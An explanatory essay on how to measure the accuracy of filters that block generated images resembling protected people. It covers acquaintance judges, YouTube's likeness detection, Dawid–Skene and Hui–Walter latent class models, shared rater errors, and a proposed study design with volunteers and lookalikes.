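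An evaluation that relies on acquaintances should ask them "who is this?" and not "how good a likeness is it?" In *What makes a face photo a 'good likeness'?*, Ritchie, Kramer and Burton (2018) had 35 people rate 75 photographs of five film stars twice for likeness. Of the variation that stayed stable between the two ratings, 64% was specific to the individual rater. Yet when the same people had to confirm that a face matched a name, they made only about 3.5 errors in 75 trials.

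A depicted person's opinion of how closely an image resembles her is a poor guide to what others would see. UNSW (2015) describes an experiment in which more than 130 students ranked ten of their own Facebook photographs from best to worst likeness. Sixteen strangers ranked the same photographs after watching a one-minute video of each student. In a later matching test, other participants did 7% worse with the students' choices than with the strangers'. *Choosing face* cites evidence that people also see their own faces in an overly flattering light. These findings do not imply that a woman would fail to recognize herself in a fake.

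Tests of police composites offer a model for using acquaintances as judges. Witnesses help to build these pictures of suspects, and researchers test the systems that produce them by asking people who know the targets to name the faces. Naming is a demanding test. *An overview of the latest developments in facial imaging* reports correct naming rates of 1–6% for the earliest composites and 12–55% for newer computer-generated ones. In *Cross-age effects on forensic face construction*, participants saw 24 composites and knew that some showed people they would not recognize. They then tried to name photographs of the 20 targets, who were football players and managers, and the researchers replaced anyone who named fewer than 16. This check distinguishes judges who found a composite unconvincing from those who did not know the face.

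### Likeness detection on YouTube

Some platforms already ask people to review possible fakes of themselves. To enroll with YouTube, an adult submits a government ID and a short selfie video, which the company uses to make a face template. Software scans each new upload once for enrolled faces. The enrolled person, or someone who helps run the channel, then reviews the matches and can archive them or request removal.

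*Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) reports that YouTube opened its likeness detection tool to all creators aged 18 and over in May, though not in every country, and that a likeness claim has been able to block a video completely since August. YouTube has since added voice matching to improve accuracy, according to *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026). TikTok is testing its own tool, according to *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (Priyadarshini, 2026).

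YouTube's help page gives no error rates. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* also noted the lack of figures on accuracy and false positives. Uploaders can now dispute a claim by arguing that the person does not appear in the video, but YouTube has not disclosed how many disputes succeed, according to *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026).

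Even if YouTube published every reviewer's decision, the data would leave out the fakes that the software missed. The tool also shows people genuine footage of themselves, so someone who archives a match may mean that it isn't her, that the clip is real, or that she doesn't mind it. Removals are no better as a measure, because YouTube makes exceptions for parody and satire and warns in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* that detection does not guarantee removal.

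When an enrolled person requests removal, YouTube may show its staff a frame from her selfie video so that they can find her in the upload. The staff are strangers to her, so this step still relies on unfamiliar face matching, with one reference photograph.

### Self-interest, distress and privacy

A depicted person may gain from saying that an image shows her, and her friends may side with her. Images of known lookalikes, already a useful test for friends and fans, can also measure this bias. If she says that 15% of them show her, readers can take that error rate into account when judging her other answers.

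Distress is harder to manage. A planned test can avoid showing anyone a sexual fake by using ordinary clothed scenes, but the evaluator then learns little about how the filter performs on nudity. Acquaintances who act as judges also learn that the woman pictured is taking part, and they may include people she would never want to see the pictures, such as a former partner. She should be able to veto any judge, although the friends who remain may be more sympathetic to her than her coworkers generally are.

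Few people know a private person's face well enough to judge whether an image shows them. A volunteer in a filter test can name some of these people, but nobody would know whom to ask about the unknown women in the Grok images.

### The Dawid–Skene model

If no judge is reliable enough to count as the truth, an evaluator can try to work out everyone's error rates from the pattern of their answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for patient records, where several observers answer the same question and the correct answer is unknown. For likeness labels it works as follows:

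1. Start with a provisional label for every image, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as correct, and calculate the share of likenesses and each rater's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these figures to calculate the probability that each image is a likeness, given who said yes and who said no.
4. Recalculate the figures in step 2 with the probabilities as weights, and repeat until they stop changing.

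Suppose that after one round, 20% of images appear to be likenesses. Rater A appears to have 95% sensitivity and specificity, while B and C each have 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity. On one image A says yes, and B and C say no. The two possibilities have these weights:

likeness: 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0304

not a likeness: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0256

The probability of a likeness is 0.0304 / (0.0304 + 0.0256), or 54%, so A narrowly outweighs B and C. In the next round, the image counts as 0.54 of a likeness that A caught and B and C missed.

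Three raters can produce eight voting patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. That is just enough to estimate seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and the share of likenesses). Swapping the two labels gives a solution that fits equally well, so the evaluator must also assume that the raters generally do better than guessing.

Multiplying the raters' probabilities is valid only if each rater behaves the same way throughout and, once the true label is fixed, one rater's error does not make another's more likely. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states both assumptions. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that the model also ignores how difficult each item is.

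### Two tests in two sets of images

An evaluator may have only two sources of labels, the filter and one panel. The proportions of their four possible answer combinations give three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: each source's sensitivity and specificity, and the share of positives in the population. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* explains Hui and Walter's solution, which is to label two populations with both sources. This gives six numbers for six unknowns, because the second population adds three numbers but only one unknown, its own share of positives.

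The table uses the earlier example, in which the filter has 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and the raters have 80% and 90%, respectively. Each set has 10,000 images.

| Answers | Set with 10% likenesses | Set with 50% likenesses |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and raters both say yes | 778 | 3,810 |
| Only the filter says yes | 352 | 1,040 |
| Only the raters say yes | 922 | 690 |
| Both say no | 7,948 | 4,460 |

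If p is the share of likenesses in a set, S and T the filter's sensitivity and specificity, and s and t the raters', the first row is:

share where both say yes = S·s·p + (1 − T)(1 − t)(1 − p)

The other rows have similar formulas. Treating the raters' answers as the truth gave recalls of 46% and 85% for sets like these. Solving the equations for both sets together gives the true recall of 95%, along with the raters' error rates and the share of likenesses in each set.

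Three conditions have to hold. The share of likenesses must differ between the sets, the filter and the raters must each have the same error rates in both sets, and their errors must be independent given the truth. Putting celebrities in one set and private people in the other would violate the second condition, because raters would already know some of the celebrities' faces. Rating the sets in separate sessions could also violate it, because raters may become stricter when likenesses are rare. The evaluator should use pictures of the same people in both sets and mix all the pictures into one queue.

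The method also needs many images. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which planned a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, estimated that 50,000 samples would be enough to measure a sensitivity of 70% to within about five percentage points.

### When everyone finds the same faces hard

Of these assumptions, independence is the least likely to hold for faces. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that in medicine, it fails when tests measure the same thing or when all of them work better on severe cases. Similarly, blur, shadow and unusual angles make a likeness hard to recognize for both software and strangers.

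In the earlier example, the filter and the raters missed the same 200 of 1,000 likenesses, so the filter's true recall of 70% appeared to be 87.5%. If neither made false alarms and the same proportions held in a second set, the Hui–Walter equations would again give a sensitivity of 87.5% for the filter, along with 100% for the raters and only 800 likenesses in the first set. The evaluator would see no sign of a problem because these wrong answers fit every count. Adding a third rater who missed the same 200 pictures would not reveal the error either.

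Even so, the method does no worse here than treating the raters' judgments as the truth. In simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biased the results, but much less than treating an imperfect test as the truth did.

Statisticians have extended the models to allow for shared errors. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes versions that add terms for tests that err together, or a hidden trait that affects every test on the same person. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out GLAD, a model that gives each rater an ability α and each item an easiness β:

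probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Everybody guesses when β is zero, and when it is negative, the image misleads able raters into the wrong answer, as some Kent pairs did. The votes on a misleading image look exactly like the votes on an easy image with the opposite true label, so the evaluator needs outside information, such as a record of who was photographed, to tell the two apart.

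Replacing the raters with several AI models does not guarantee independent judgments. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges on language tasks were worth only about two independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points to shared training data and model families as reasons for such dependence. *JABER* (2026) jointly estimates the shared bias of human and AI annotators and the correctness of each label. This could help an evaluator choose which labels to recheck, but rechecking a label for a face would still require someone who knows the correct answer.

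### A study of one filter

The following design combines the three approaches to evaluate a filter that blocks generated images resembling anyone on its list of protected people. The sizes are suggestions.

Forty adults, four from each of ten workplaces or university classes, agree to go on the protected list. Each supplies 15 varied photographs: five for requests, five as references and five as test pictures with known answers. For every protected person, the evaluator recruits a consenting lookalike from somewhere else, who stays off the list and supplies five photographs for requests and five test pictures. People should choose the lookalikes, because the filter's own software might select only the pairs it cannot easily tell apart.

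| Images | Number | What the record establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from a protected person's photograph | 1,000 | Her photograph went in |
| Generated from a lookalike's photograph | 1,000 | Somebody else's photograph went in |
| Generated from a description of an invented person | 1,000 | Nobody's photograph went in |
| Real photographs of protected people and lookalikes | 400 | Who is in the picture |

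Every request asks for an ordinary scene with the person in new clothes against a new background, so that judges cannot recognize the original snapshot. The evaluator generates and saves all the images with the filter off, then runs the filter on them. This lets judges see the images it would have blocked as well as those it would have let through.

Each protected person looks at 85 pictures in random order (25 of each generated kind and ten real photographs) and answers whether each shows her. Three colleagues who know all four volunteers in their workplace look at all 340 of that group's pictures and name anyone they recognize. Any of the four might appear, or none, so a colleague can't just expect to see the friend who recruited them. Afterward, the colleagues name the four volunteers from clear photographs, and the evaluator replaces any colleague who can't. Five strangers also judge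 each picture next to the reference photographs, so the study can measure how much using strangers' labels would have changed the result.

At ten seconds per picture, each of the 30 colleagues would need about an hour, for a total of about 28 hours. Recruiting them would probably take longer than the judging.

The evaluator should report the filter's results separately for each standard:

| Standard | Pictures that count as likenesses | Check on the standard |
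|---|---|---|
| Source record | All 1,000 made from protected people's photographs | None needed for the input, but it does not cover the output |
| The person herself | Those she says show her | Her errors on the real photographs |
| Colleagues | Those in which at least two of three name her | Their errors on the real photographs, and how often they name her in pictures of invented people |
| Strangers | Those that at least three of five accept | The same, with accepting in place of naming |

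Suppose the filter blocks 850 of the 1,000 pictures made from protected people's photographs. Colleagues recognize the right person in 700 of the pictures, and the filter blocks 665 of those. The filter therefore stops 85% of attempts to use a protected person's photograph and 95% of the resulting pictures that colleagues recognize. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the generator often fails to preserve the person's face. If two colleagues name a protected person in a picture made from a lookalike's photograph, the picture is a likeness by their standard but a false match by the source record. The report should give the number of such pictures.

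Judged against the source record, the filter's false alarm rate is the share of lookalike and invented pictures it blocks. The evaluator can also run the Dawid–Skene calculation on the strangers' answers to the 400 real photographs and compare its estimates with the known answers. If the calculation badly overstates the strangers' accuracy on those photographs, its estimates for the generated faces are unlikely to be right.

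A filter may handle one woman's face unusually well or badly, so 25 pictures of her are not 25 independent tests. For a result of 90%, the margin of error would be about ±2 percentage points if all 1,000 pictures were independent, and about ±9 points if each person's pictures all succeeded or failed together. The evaluator should calculate the margin by resampling people instead of pictures. With only ten protected people from each of four demographic groups, the margin for one group could reach ±19 points, so comparing groups would need many more volunteers.
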